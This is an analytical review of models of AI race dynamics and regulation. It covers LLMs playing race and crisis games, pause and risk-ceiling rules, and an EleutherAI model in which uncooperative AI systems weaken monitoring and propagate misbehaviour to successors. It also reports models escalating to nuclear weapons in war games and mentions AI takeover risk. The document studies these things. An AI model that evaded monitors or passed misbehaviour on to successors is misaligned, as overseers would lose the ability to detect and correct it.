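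The players also had little to lose, since the 100-point prize was worth £2 and the whole experiment took about twenty minutes. Their indifference to whether the risk was 60 or 90 percent is therefore poor evidence that a government would ignore a rising chance of catastrophe. A modeller can more reasonably assume that actors behave in varied ways and tend to react to rivals, but should test a wide range of strengths for that reaction.

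### Intelligence Rising

The players on Prolific had two possible moves and could not talk to each other. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018, players can also negotiate, spy, pass laws and go to war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

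A session usually has 8 to 12 players and lasts four to five hours on average. The players form four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team describes two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among possible advances. Teams commit to their choices before seeing anyone else's, and can keep some secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The research leads towards "radically transformative AI", which is roughly AGI or beyond, and a final roll determines whether a team's system is safe.

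According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, companies in the games usually stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own research. The teams tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the bloc that was behind often attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and in those games they often defected. Strong early safety policies sometimes lost momentum as players turned to other goals.

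No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. The timetable probably explains some of this. Several teams often reached the final technology on the last turn, when waiting meant ending the game without it and there was no future cooperation to protect.

The facilitators also had a lot of influence. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. They completed a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence is their recollection. Some patterns also come partly from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead and cause new problems unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually reacted late.

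Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. To limit them, each facilitator wrote down observations alone before a fourth author, who had not run any games, led a joint discussion. But the facilitators had been exchanging experiences for years, so their observations were not independent.

The players were not typical either. At least 39 games included people who worked in or were training for AI development or governance, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the games more realistic. The lack of any delay is also more surprising with such players, who should be unusually willing to wait, unless they were acting out how they believe companies behave.

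These games can supply mechanisms for a long-run model, such as a laggard sabotaging the leader or an election ending an agreement, but not probabilities. "Common" defection in a "few" games doesn't give a yearly collapse rate, and a different facilitator might have judged the same moves differently.

### Language models in the same race

Games with people are slow and expensive, but a language model can play thousands of rounds cheaply. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-company race. Each model played 30 races against itself. Most of the seven are smaller, cheaper versions, although the subtitle refers to "Frontier LLMs". Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fit that description best.

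The table shows how often people, the evolutionary model with close copying, and five of the language models played Unsafe at each maximum risk of a setback.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
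| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Claude Sonnet 5 was cautious overall, playing Unsafe in 22 percent of its moves in the first five rounds.

Pham and colleagues call these policies extreme because most models kept to a narrow band of behaviour, often close to always Safe or always Unsafe, while individual people covered the whole range at every level of risk. They used a clustering program to group the first five rounds of all players' races into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's into three. GPT-5.4-nano is an exception, since about half of its races fitted no common pattern.

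GPT-5.4-nano also shows why matching people's average behavior isn't enough. It played Unsafe in 54 percent of the first five rounds, compared with 56 percent for people. But when Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict the next move, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. A treaty that changes what rivals do could therefore work on one population and fail on the other. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent, although it was much more cautious.

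Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played the races with more than two companies. GPT-5-nano's share of Unsafe moves was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83 and 87 percent. These figures don't isolate the effect of more competitors, because the payoffs changed too. By the game's formula, each company gains 1 point in a round where everyone plays Safe in a two-player race, but loses 0.2 points in a five-player race.

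It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. Its choices could also change when the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with arbitrary letters. Larger models may well understand the game better, but a plausible sequence of moves doesn't show that they understand it.

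The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told models how willing their company's chief executive was to take risks, on a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for gambling was almost unrelated to Unsafe play.

### Can language models stand in for governments?

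Governments have more options than Safe and Unsafe, so simulations that offer more choices are a fairer test. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities in four simulated crises, including one over Taiwan and one over the Arctic. The players chose economic, security and political actions from menus of three to six options. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent, about what picking at random would produce.

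The drop may be partly due to the set-up. The students heard the results of the first round before making their second choices, whereas a model given the published prompt must answer for both rounds at once. A fairer test might find better agreement, but there is no evidence yet that models can match human decisions over the dozens of rounds that a long-run simulation would need.

The models' explanations also mostly stressed stability and cooperation, with little openly adversarial reasoning, even though their actions became more severe in the second round. By contrast, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one earlier war-game study in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons, and another in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States. Whether a simulated government looks peaceful or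 reckless may therefore depend as much on the model and its role as on the policy under study.

On this evidence, language models can't stand in for governments when the aim is to estimate how likely a race or a treaty is. A modeller using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at the lowest risk would find that everyone races, while one using GPT-5-nano would find restraint nearly everywhere. Running either model more times wouldn't correct this. Pham and colleagues don't treat model output as a replacement for human participants. Even a model that matched the people in these studies would have matched Prolific users or students, since neither comparison included officials who had made such decisions.

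Language models are more useful for finding holes in a simulation's rules before people play it and for suggesting moves the designer had not considered. If governments come to rely on them for strategic advice, tests like these would also show how the models tend to behave as advisers and how much their advice depends on the wording of the question.

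## Pauses, risk ceilings and deadlines

In the racing models, companies under a common rule faced much less danger than companies that raced, but the models did not specify what the rule should contain. A government could order a pause, limit the computing power used to develop more capable AI, or cap the danger itself. Gan compares these options in a model from autumn 2026, in which a laboratory obeys whatever rule the regulator sets. Most of the model's key numbers come from proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026.

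### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four options for American regulation:

- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power, or compute, to serve customers
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research
- a rule that only AI models at least nine months old may help with AI research
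- a cap on each company's risk, such as 1 percent a month, which independent assessors with access to the company would judge

Safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes AI more capable, so under the second option companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used this compute to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

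The AI Futures Project thinks a risk cap would be best if assessors could run it well, because it rewards slowing down only when that makes AI safer. In its example, which underlies Gan's racing model, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of irreversible AI takeover, and China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. A cap reduces the risk to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead.

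The cap in this example averages roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the three would reach a total risk of 40 percent, or an accumulated hazard of 0.51, in 17 months. If the cap stretched the takeoff to 30 months, each company would have to average about 0.6 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

China's progress limits what the United States can do alone. The same group also has a slower, international plan that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The American think tank IFP would have companies slow automated AI research only once it crossed a threshold for severe risk, by moving resources from it into safety or new applications.

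### The model

Gan's laboratory has an amount of compute $K$ that doubles every six months. It puts a share $x$ into capability research and a share $s$ into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. At full speed, these shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Capability $F$ rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}.$$

Quadrupling research compute therefore doubles the speed of progress. The factor $\phi(F)$ rises tenfold over the takeoff because AI becomes more useful for research as it improves.

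Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, $S$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 0.086\,a\,y(s), \qquad y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}.$$

Here $y(s)$ is the speed of learning when a share $s$ of compute goes to safety research, relative to the speed at the usual 5 percent share. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so putting all compute into safety research makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. The unknown is $a$, the productivity of safety research.

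Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

The bracketed terms are state hazard and step hazard, and both rise with capability. Each additional 0.69 of knowledge halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, so Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation would cut total risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats the regulation as a year's pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share. For risk to fall that much, each month of this research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A productivity of 1 means this estimate is right, and 0.5 means research produces half as much knowledge.

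### Two promises

The regulator in the model promises to keep the monthly hazard at or below a ceiling of 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that AI will reach every level of capability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. This deadline covers every level because a rival could overtake at any of them.

A laboratory could easily meet the deadline by racing. To stay under the risk ceiling as well, it has to learn enough about safety in the time available, and Gan calculates the minimum this requires.

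Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is about 57 times the ceiling and means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. Since $\log_2 57$ is about 5.8, safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all compute in safety research and a productivity of 1, each halving takes $0.69/(0.086 \times 2.74)$, or about 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, 18 from a full-speed takeoff and 12 from the permitted delay.

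At half the productivity, the same learning would take 34.4 months, which exceeds the 30-month limit. Meeting the limit requires a productivity of at least $17.2/30$, or about 0.57. If a regulator can't rule out a lower value, no rule can guarantee that both promises are kept.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because a laboratory that spent all 30 months and all its compute on safety would never build the final model.

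### Learning first

Gan therefore looks for a policy that leaves enough compute for development. Under "learn-then-replay", the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research for a year while capability stands still. It then follows the full-speed path exactly one year late. Compute quadruples during that year, so capability research that would have taken half the laboratory's compute a year earlier now takes an eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety.

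This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. At that level, the first year adds 1.96 of knowledge and the remaining 18 months add 2.78. The total of 4.74 is just enough to divide the hazard by about 115. This factor is twice the earlier 57 because the laboratory now advances at full pace, which adds as much step hazard as state hazard. If the lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out is between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any policy could guarantee both promises.

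Gan compares a total risk of 8 percent under learn-then-replay with 75 percent at full speed, but the first figure assumes a productivity of 0.69 and the second a productivity of 1. With the same underlying hazards and a productivity of 0.69, Gan's equations give a full-speed risk of about 88 percent. At a productivity of 1, learn-then-replay has a total risk of 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The policy looks very good at either productivity, although all of these figures depend on the AI Futures Project's guesses.

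Customers receive no service for 30 months. In Gan's measure, which counts both the amount and the quality of service, they lose everything over two years but only 13 percent over five, because more compute and better AI make the later years far more valuable. The model leaves out whether a company could survive that long without this revenue.

Better evidence about productivity would let the regulator keep the promises with a smaller loss of services to customers. If the regulator can rule out a productivity below 1, the version of the policy with the smallest loss has only 7.5 months of learning. During the replay, 21 percent of compute then goes to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, but still about half over two years. At a productivity of 1, total risk is 8 percent, which only just meets the ceiling.

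### Comparing the six rules

Gan also compares six simpler rules, including variants of the AI Futures Project's options. The table shows the change in total risk from 75 percent, in percentage points. Gan adjusts each rule to cause a one-year delay at each productivity level, except the safety floor, which causes no delay.

| Rule | What it fixes | What depends on productivity | Change at productivity 1 | Change at productivity 0.25 |
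|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Dates | Total risk | −58.6 | −15.3 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | Dates | Total risk | −54.8 | −20.8 |
| Pause, with all compute for customers | Dates | Total risk | −12.3 | −6.4 |
| Only older models may assist research | Dates | Total risk | −6.8 | +12.1 |
| Safety floor, taken from customers' compute | Dates | Total risk | −29.1 | −7.4 |
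| Risk ceiling | Highest permitted hazard | Dates and total risk | −10.5 | +24.5 |

Five of these rules fix the dates because they set how the laboratory uses its compute or models regardless of the hazard. Under a ceiling, the laboratory must wait until its AI is safe enough, so weak safety research causes delay. If the ceiling stays at 0.0492, the delay is 12 months at a productivity of 1, 25 months at 0.5 and 52 months at 0.25.

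The ceiling does surprisingly badly because Gan's laboratory develops at full speed until the hazard reaches the ceiling, and only then slows down and moves compute into safety. Total risk is 64.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for learn-then-replay under the same ceiling and deadline. In principle, a laboratory could keep the hazard at the ceiling for all 30 months, for a total risk of 77 percent, slightly more than in the full-speed takeoff. A regulator who wants low total risk therefore needs to limit the accumulated hazard, or at least require early safety research.

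The last column assumes that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk when safety research is weak. If the underlying hazards stay the same instead, weaker research makes full speed more dangerous too. When research is half as productive, the original ceiling raises total risk from 75 to 81.6 percent under the table's assumption, but lowers it from 93.5 to 88.1 percent if the hazards stay the same. The ceiling misses the deadline by more than a year in both cases.

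The AI Futures Project prefers a risk ceiling to fixed shares partly because fixed shares add most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak. It expects extra time to be more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, however, early research is more valuable because it protects every later model. When Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the ceiling lowers total risk by 65.0 points, slightly more than the 63.2 points from minimum shares.

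In these results, minimum shares reduce total risk more reliably than the ceiling does. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research and later danger, minimum shares lower it by 15 to 71 points, while the ceiling's effect ranges from raising it by 24 points to lowering it by 74. But if safety research produced no knowledge, minimum shares would raise total risk by 5.4 points, because the laboratory would spend longer with dangerous models.

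A year's pause at the start would lower total risk by 4.7 points even then. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory moves through the most dangerous levels faster afterwards. This benefit disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8. It also depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If rushing makes each advance disproportionately dangerous, the stored-up compute could make the pause harmful. The AI Futures Project worries about this with international agreements, because their collapse could release a lot of unused compute at once.

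### When a pause helps most

A month's pause adds safety knowledge, which reduces the hazard still to come, but it also means another month with the current AI. If $m$ is the knowledge gained in the month, $A$ the accumulated hazard still ahead and $w$ the monthly hazard of standing still, the pause lowers total risk when

$$mA > w.$$

At the start of Gan's takeoff, $mA$ is $0.086 \times 1.39$, or about 0.12, and $w$ is only about 0.002, so a pause is well worth it. Most of the hazard still lies ahead until quite late, but by month 15.9 a pause is no longer worth it, because standing still has become dangerous and little time remains for new knowledge to help.

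*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) recommends, for many cases, moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Once researchers have the real system, they can test it in controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom therefore assumes a burst of safety progress lasting weeks or months, about a year of somewhat slower gains, and then diminishing returns. The best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years.

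Gan tests how much difference such assumptions make. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best time for a one-year pause is still the start. If half the early knowledge also loses its value by the end, the best time moves to month 9.2, and total risk falls to 27 percent instead of 30. Early and late pauses are therefore almost equally good in this example. But a threefold improvement is modest compared with the burst Bostrom has in mind, and a larger one would strengthen the case for waiting.

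Safety test results could also determine when a pause should end. In another version of Bostrom's model, developers deploy early if their system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it fails. Testing helps only if developers are willing to act on the results.

### The case against a long delay

Bostrom mainly considers what timing would be best for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Suppose people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 if it succeeds. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy unless the risk that it kills everyone exceeds $1 - 40/1400$, or about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the threshold falls to about 33 percent.

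Waiting can still be better if it makes the launch safer. Let $P$ be the risk of launching now and $r$ the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one. In the simplest version of the model, people gain life expectancy by waiting as long as

$$rP + m_1 > m_0(1-P).$$

With remaining lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, $m_0$ is 2.5 percent and $m_1$ about 0.07 percent. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If $r$ is 10 percent a year, the best choice is to wait about nine and a half years, until the risk has fallen to 19 percent. If $r$ is 1 percent, the risk falls too slowly to justify waiting, and an immediate launch is better. If $r$ is 100 percent, the risk falls so quickly that three years are enough.

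These results are sensitive to the death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, much less than 2.5 percent, because many people alive today are young. With a constant death rate of 0.75 percent, the best wait in the 10 percent case rises to about 21 years. The real best wait would lie between the results for these two rates, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

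The choice of whose lives to count matters even more. If the aim is the survival of humanity, including future generations, the relevant background danger is extinction from other causes. If that danger is 0.1 percent a year and success would end it, the best wait in the same example is about 39 years. Bostrom leaves this wider perspective to later work. Damon Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational to accept even for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors should accept more.

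In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's conclusion as accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that a view that counts only existing people should not guide society's decisions. One reply was that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and care relatively little even about living people in other countries. This may describe how governments behave, but it doesn't show that they are right.

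The disagreement hardly matters for a one-year delay. With the AI Futures Project's numbers, a year of regulation lowers total risk by 35 percentage points, while less than 1 percent of the world's population dies in that year. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should accept that delay. A delay until 2040 is much harder to judge, because far more people would die while waiting and each further year might reduce risk by less.

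Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong that his equations leave out. It could move AI development to less careful countries or into military programmes. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Enforcing a pause might require such strong government powers that the world became more totalitarian, or a temporary pause might turn into a permanent ban. Most of these problems become more serious the longer a pause has to last.

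### Weak points in the guarantees

Gan represents the rival only by the 12-month deadline, but the models of strategic rivals in an earlier section suggest that the rival's behaviour would depend on what the leader does. China might slow down too, which would allow a longer delay, or it might speed up. A pause could also slow China directly because, according to the AI Futures Project, much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. The project estimates the American lead in capabilities alone at four to eight months.

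Gan's formulas show how much the permitted delay matters if the ceiling stays the same.

| Permitted delay | Minimum productivity for any rule | Minimum for learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 24 months | 0.41 | 0.48 |

With a six-month deadline, learn-then-replay works only if safety research is nearly as productive as Gan estimates. An agreement that gave both countries another year would help more than most plausible improvements to the domestic rule.

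A ceiling also requires somebody to measure the hazard, which is harder than checking compute shares. The AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several independent assessors, but notes that an existing risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, contains no numerical estimates of risk. Companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

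Measurement errors could be large. To allow for assessors who might underestimate the hazard by half, a regulator would have to set the ceiling half as high. Meeting that ceiling takes one more halving of the hazard, which raises the productivity that learn-then-replay needs from 0.69 to 0.79. Allowing for a tenfold underestimate would raise it to 1.03. Estimates of AI risk differ by more than tenfold. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, compared with 75 percent in the scenario, although the questions differed.

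When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 5 percent and tightens the ceiling in proportion, the productivities required to keep the two promises stay the same. They depend on how far safety research has to reduce the hazard, which is still a factor of 57.

The productivity estimate is just as uncertain. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that a year of regulation would leave a total risk of 60 percent instead of 40, Gan's method would give a productivity only about 0.42 times as high. With the hazards refitted to match and the ceiling unchanged, the fastest possible learning would take more than 31 months, so no rule could meet the 30-month limit.

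Learn-then-replay also depends on early safety knowledge still working for much stronger models. For example, a laboratory could spend a year learning to control AI that automates coding, then find that many of its methods fail on the stronger AI that this system helps to build. If half of the early knowledge loses its value over the takeoff, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07, even if all spare compute goes to safety research. The minimum for any policy is then 0.49, so another policy might work with a productivity below 1.07, but Gan's bounds don't identify one.

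## Keeping oversight when AI systems build their successors

Gan's model assumes that a laboratory can get safety research done by devoting computing power to it. But if AI systems come to do most of the work of AI development, they will probably do most of the safety research too, and its quality will depend on whether they cooperate with the people overseeing them. The EleutherAI model, mentioned earlier for its two pools of AI labour, is an attempt to calculate the consequences. David Johnston, its main author, published it in 2026, and AI systems did most of the derivations and gathered most of the evidence.

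In the model, AI cooperation and human monitoring form a feedback loop. Cooperative AI helps people build better monitoring, which keeps the next generation cooperative, while uncooperative AI weakens monitoring, which makes the next generation harder to correct.

### What the model tracks

AI labour here means the work AI systems do to build further AI, measured against the human labour spent on the same job. When the two are equal, which EleutherAI calls parity, removing the AI would halve the pace of progress. The model counts labour by task, so an AI system that misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks contributes 5 percent of its labour to the uncooperative pool. Work counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently mature later audit would flag it and it tends to pass the same behaviour on to later systems.

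*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI operates outside human control with no clear way of regaining it. The EleutherAI model tracks only the uncooperative share and contains no such event.

Uncooperative labour has two sources. *Leakage* happens when people or cooperative AI systems try to build a cooperative successor and partly fail. For example, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that safe models trained repeatedly on their own outputs could become less safe with each round, although nothing in the training encouraged it. *Self-propagation* happens when uncooperative labour produces more uncooperative labour.

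Developers find some of this misbehaviour and fix some of what they find. The model represents this with three stocks: problems developers have documented but not fixed ($b$), problems they have fixed ($s$), and everything that lets misbehaviour go unnoticed ($e$). The observed fraction of misbehaviour is $(b+s)/(b+s+e)$, but only the fixed fraction, $O_{\text{fix}} = s/(b+s+e)$, limits the uncooperative pool.

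People and cooperative AI add to the documented stock, and problems move from there to the fixed stock at a constant rate. The third stock, $e$, grows because larger and more complicated AI operations are harder to watch, even if nobody is hiding anything, and because uncooperative labour works against monitoring. EleutherAI assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour adds twice as much to $e$ as a unit of cooperative labour adds to monitoring, but says it has no strong reason for choosing a factor of 2.

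### The central equation

Let $q_u$ and $q_c$ be the uncooperative and cooperative shares of AI labour, which add up to 1, and let $q_h$ be the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. The uncooperative share then changes as follows:

$$q_u' = \gamma\left(\frac{F_u}{F} - q_u\right), \qquad F_u = (1 - O_{\text{fix}})\,(k_{cu}\,q_c + k_{hu}\,q_h + k_{uu}\,q_u).$$

$F$ is all new AI labour and $F_u$ is the uncooperative part. If 20 percent of new labour is uncooperative but only 10 percent of existing labour is, the uncooperative share rises. The factor $\gamma$ determines how quickly new systems replace old ones. EleutherAI sets it at 1.75, based on a major model release about every six months.

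The second bracket adds up the sources of uncooperative labour. The first two terms are leakage from cooperative AI and from people, whose efforts to build cooperative AI sometimes produce uncooperative AI instead. The central estimate for both $k_{cu}$ and $k_{hu}$ is 0.062, or about 6 percent of that effort. The last term is self-propagation, where a $k_{uu}$ of 1 means that uncooperative labour reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative labour does. The factor $1 - O_{\text{fix}}$ then removes the labour that developers intercept. They discard 70 percent of it, and the rest becomes cooperative.

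At the start, human labour is five times AI labour, and 5 percent of the AI labour is uncooperative. Human leakage contributes 0.31 to the bracket, AI leakage 0.06 and self-propagation 0.05. Developers observe half of all misbehaviour and have fixed 28 percent of the total, which leaves 0.30 of the 5.92 units of new labour uncooperative, or 5.1 percent. The uncooperative share therefore hardly changes at first. EleutherAI chose the leakage rate to produce this result, assuming that today's share is roughly steady.

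As human labour becomes relatively less important, leakage from AI replaces leakage from people at the same rate, so that change alone makes little difference. But self-propagation grows from 12 percent of the bracket at the start to 84 percent once the share has settled.

### A clock that counts growth in AI labour

People disagree about how fast AI labour will grow, so EleutherAI measures progress by the amount of growth instead of by calendar time. The measure is $\sigma = \ln(A/A_0)$, where $A$ is the current amount of AI labour and $A_0$ is the starting amount, and $q_u'$ is the change in the uncooperative share per unit of $\sigma$. In calendar time, the uncooperative AI labour, the rest of the AI labour and the total all grow at rates that contain the same speed factor. Dividing the growth of either part by the growth of the total cancels that factor, so the uncooperative share follows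 the same curve in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, and only the dates differ.

To estimate dates, EleutherAI assumes that AI labour doubles every five months, with a plausible range of three to seven. AI labour then matches human labour after about a year and reaches ten times human labour about 1.4 years after that. The second interval would be ten months if the doubling time were three months, and almost two years if it were seven.

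The speed of AI labour growth cancels out only if everything else in the model, including repairs, speeds up with it. EleutherAI estimates from Anthropic's reports on its models that known kinds of misbehaviour halve in about four months. If AI labour doubles every five months, this gives a fix rate of about 1.27 per unit of $\sigma$. If it doubled every three months and repairs took just as long, the fix rate would be only 0.76. With the other values unchanged, the equations would then have no equilibrium short of a fully uncooperative pool. At a seven-month doubling time, the uncooperative share would settle near 19 percent.

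The speed of takeoff may matter a great deal. If people have to approve or test each fix, slower growth in AI labour leaves time for more fixes before that labour doubles. EleutherAI acknowledges a similar problem, that new systems might not replace old ones fast enough to keep up with AI growth if people limit the pace of replacement.

### The central run

In the central run, the uncooperative share starts at 5 percent and passes 10 percent about 1.4 years after parity. It passes 20 percent only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour, more than five years after parity, and then settles near 25 percent. EleutherAI treats any share above 10 percent as high risk but says the exact line is somewhat arbitrary.

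Weaker oversight causes much of this increase. By the time the uncooperative share settles, the observed fraction has fallen from 50 to 34 percent and the fixed fraction from 28 to 19 percent. If the fixed fraction had stayed at 28 percent, the uncooperative share would have settled at about 16 percent.

The starting figure of 5 percent is also uncertain. OpenAI's monitoring and Google DeepMind's tests both suggested misbehaviour in about 2.5 percent of cases, and EleutherAI doubled this on the assumption that monitors miss half. If they miss 70 percent, the true figure would be 8.3 percent. DeepMind's rate fell to a fraction of a percent when the test scenarios were more natural.

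### How far the sampled runs spread

EleutherAI also ran the model hundreds of times with different values for seven of its parameters. In 35 percent of these runs, the uncooperative share stayed below 10 percent over the long term.

Runs that end above 20 percent usually rise faster than the central run. Half of them pass 20 percent by the time AI labour is ten times human labour, when the central run is only passing 10 percent. The fastest quarter pass 20 percent within about five months of parity, and the slowest quarter take more than three years. A further 12 percent of the high-risk runs settle between 10 and 20 percent.

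The figure of 35 percent depends heavily on the range chosen for leakage from AI. EleutherAI gave 18 percent of the draws a leakage rate between 0.22 and 0.95, to allow for worlds in which alignment is very hard. All of these runs end above the 10 percent line, even with the most favourable values for everything else. Without these runs, about 43 percent would have ended well.

The horizon is also extremely long. The runs continue until $\sigma$ reaches 220, about 130 years at a five-month doubling time. By then AI labour has grown by a factor of around $10^{95}$, which no physical economy could achieve. Most bad runs cross the line long before then, but a run that crosses it very late counts as a failure even if AI labour could never grow that far.

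### What would change the outcome

The next table shows where the central run settles after a single change. The results for a 4 percent advantage in self-propagation and for doubling both monitoring and repair come from solving the model's equations, and the other results are EleutherAI's.

| Change to the central run | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Half as much leakage from AI | Just under 10% |
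| Uncooperative labour reproduces itself 30% less effectively | About 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | About 10% |
| Problems fixed six times as fast | About 10% |
| Problems fixed almost instantly | 8% |
| Monitoring and speed of repair both doubled | 8% |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces itself 4% more effectively | 100% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself | 1.5% |

Faster repair has a limited effect because developers can't fix problems they haven't found. Doubling both monitoring and the speed of repair achieves about as much as fixing every known problem almost instantly. Changing only the human inputs, such as how much leakage people cause, has no effect on the long-run share because human labour eventually becomes negligible.

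The row with a 4 percent advantage shows that the central result is fragile. If uncooperative labour reproduces even slightly better than cooperative labour, it eventually takes over completely, though in this case only after a very long time. EleutherAI has no good measurement of self-propagation. It assumed the two reproduce equally well, partly because cooperative systems could copy any strategy that works for uncooperative ones.

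The last row is the strongest reason to doubt the 25 percent. Most misbehaviour today doesn't make the next generation of AI misbehave, yet the model assumes all of it does, because EleutherAI expects this kind of misbehaviour to become more common. If it stays rare, the model's equations predict a small and stable problem. The Singapore Consensus likewise describes current results as early evidence about specific capabilities, not evidence that today's systems can cause full loss of control. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI's short illustrated guide to the model, says the most important thing to understand is what happens when misbehaviour no longer needs human help.

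Holding the rates constant also hides some of the danger, because they may change over time. For example, a new way for misbehaviour to spread might work briefly before developers block it. Even a temporary setback like this can do permanent damage, while a spell of good luck adds little lasting safety. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation fluctuate, the proportion of good runs fell from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent.

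### Early warning

EleutherAI ultimately wants an early warning system that would show governments and companies whether they are on a safe path before they have to choose between burdensome restrictions and none. The model suggests a simple alarm, which would go off if audits at parity find misbehaviour in more than 2.5 percent of tasks, the estimated level today.

| | At parity | When AI labour is five times human labour |
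|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome if the alarm stays silent | 60% | 79% |
| Chance of a good outcome if the alarm sounds | 29% | 22% |
| Bad runs in which the alarm sounds | 88% | 93% |
| Good runs in which the alarm sounds | 67% | 49% |

The first two rows come from EleutherAI, and the other two are calculated from them and from the share of runs that end well, 35 percent. At parity, the alarm catches most bad runs, but it also sounds in two thirds of the good ones. Waiting for the later reading improves the odds but takes about a year longer, and many of the fastest failures have passed 20 percent by then.

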